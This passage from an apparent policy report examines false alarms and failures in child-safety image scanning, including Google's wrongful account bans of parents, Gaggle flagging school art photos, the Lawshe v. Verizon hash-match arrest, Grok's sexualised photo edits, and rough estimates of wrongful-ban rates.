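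xAI announced in mid-January that it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing. The company could therefore have had stricter rules from the start, and the episode looks more like a failure of policy and testing than a limit of what classifiers can do. A system that compares the request with the photo should easily recognise "put her in a bikini" as a sexualised edit when the photo shows a schoolgirl.

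None of these official steps established how many of the people making the requests were minors, or how many of the victims were their classmates. In March 2026 three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, alleging that someone had used its technology to turn ordinary photos of them into sexual images. Their lawsuit is more similar to the school cases, but it concerns pictures of minors and does not establish how often pupils upload each other's photos to Grok.

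### Photos for a doctor

The opposite failure is a false alarm. The best-known example, reported by The New York Times in 2022, involved a father in San Francisco whom the newspaper called Mark. In February 2021, his toddler son had a painful swelling of the genitals. A nurse asked for photos before a video appointment, and the parents took some on Mark's phone. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

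The phone had automatically copied the photos to Mark's Google account. Two days later Google disabled the account for "harmful content". He lost his email, contacts and years of family photos. He also lost his phone number, because Google provided his mobile service. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google refused to restore the account.

The picture was new, so hash matching could not have found it. Google's classifier flagged it, and the company reported him to NCMEC. The San Francisco police obtained the contents of his account and investigated him. They concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google did not give the account back.

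Human review was supposed to prevent this kind of mistake. Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos, and that they had later flagged a video in Mark's account that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought it was probably an innocent family moment. The reviewers had close-up pictures of a child's genitals but not the nurse's request or the doctor's diagnosis, which would have explained the pictures far better than another look at the skin.

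The newspaper found a second father, in Houston, who had photographed his son for a doctor and lost his account in the same month. The police cleared him too.

An assistant would normally receive the context that Google's reviewers lacked, because a parent who uploads a photo of a rash to ChatGPT is likely to type a question about it. This helps only if the company's process shows the reviewer that question. An adult can also explain himself to the police and to a newspaper, as both fathers did, while a 13-year-old who had photographed their own rash might not tell anyone.

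### A child's own video

A later case is closer to the subject of this report because a child made and uploaded the material. The New York Times reported in 2023 on a mother in Australia whose seven-year-old son had filmed himself dancing naked and put the video on YouTube through her account. Google disabled the whole account, so she lost access to her email and other files as well as YouTube.

The flag was more understandable here than in Mark's case. The video showed a naked child, and a service has good reason to remove it quickly, since strangers could have copied it. The mistake was treating the account holder as a likely offender. Google eventually restored the account through a new appeals process that lets users explain the circumstances.

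An AI assistant could face almost the same problem if a young child played with a parent's phone and sent the assistant a silly picture. Because the chat is private, the service would have fewer viewers to protect the child from, so it could block the picture and ask for an explanation before closing the account.

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an AI assistant wrongly reporting a child for sending an innocent picture, though some may have happened. OpenAI and Anthropic have scanned uploads on a large scale for only a few years, and the child's family would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

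### Art photographs at school

School monitoring software also raises false alarms. Many US districts use it to scan what pupils write and store in their school accounts. In Lawrence, Kansas, a program called Gaggle flagged pictures by pupils in a photography class as possible nudity. By the time administrators called the pupils in, the software had already removed the pictures from their school accounts, according to the Associated Press. Pupils who had kept copies on their own devices were able to show that the pictures were harmless.

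This case resembles the use of an assistant in that the pupils were minors who had taken the photos themselves for schoolwork. But they had stored the photos in a school account and had not asked anyone about them. The alert also went to people who knew the pupils, whereas a reviewer at an AI company would be a stranger with much less information and no easy way to ask for more.

Deleting the pictures first made the mistake harder to correct, because a pupil without a copy could not have shown what the picture contained. An assistant that blocks a photo should keep the photo available for an appeal, unless it appears to be illegal. The district said it later adjusted the software to reduce false alarms.

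The Lawrence case also includes a count, which is rare among case reports. The Associated Press obtained records of about 1,200 incidents that Gaggle had flagged there over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. The remaining share, a little over a third, cannot serve as the precision of an image classifier, because the incidents involved text as well as pictures and officials decided what counted as an issue. The count also leaves out the warning signs that the software missed.

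Several current and former pupils sued the district in 2025, arguing that the monitoring violated their constitutional rights. A public school is part of the government, so the US Constitution limits what it may search. Those limits do not normally apply to private companies such as OpenAI or Google, so a child who objected to an assistant's scanning would have to rely mainly on privacy and consumer law.

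### Lawshe v. Verizon

A hash match led to a false accusation against William Lawshe, a Florida man who stored files in Verizon's cloud service. According to his lawsuit, Synchronoss, which ran the storage for Verizon, matched a picture in his account with a listed hash and reported it to NCMEC as apparent CSAM. Police arrested him. The woman in the picture was an adult, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

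If the software matched the right picture, the error was in the list or in how the company interpreted it, and a stricter matching threshold would not have helped. The case also shows how a match can seem more certain than it is, because each organisation that receives a report may assume an earlier one has checked the age of the person in the picture.

Lawshe sued both companies. Section 2258B, described earlier, generally protects a company that reports in error, but not one that acts with malice or recklessly disregards certain risks. In a lawsuit like this, the court therefore has to examine how the company checked the match before reporting the user, not just whether the report was wrong.

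Of the false alarms described here, Lawshe's least resembles a case of a child using an assistant. He was an adult, the picture showed an adult, and he had stored it without asking for help. But an assistant that used the same hash list could repeat the error. Older teenagers might be at particular risk, because a picture of an 18- or 19-year-old can easily look like a picture of a minor.

### From single cases to rates

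Mark's well-documented case alone disproves the claim that human review always catches a classifier's mistakes. If the court confirms the family's account, Raine's case will show that an assistant can recognise injuries in a teenager's photos over several weeks without any person finding out.

Neither case shows how often this happens. Google disabled about 270,000 accounts over CSAM in 2021, and The New York Times found two fathers who had lost theirs by mistake, so the error rate was at least one in 135,000. If newspapers report only one in a thousand wrongful bans, the real number would be about 2,000, or 0.7% of the accounts.

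The cases that become public are also unusual. Raine's parents learned about the photos only because they searched his devices after he died. Other parents may never look, or may find that their child deleted the chats. People accused over an innocent picture risk their reputation by complaining, and a teenager who sent a nude selfie has even more reason to stay silent.

Successes are even harder to find, because when an assistant persuades a child to show a cut to a parent, no lawsuit or news story follows.
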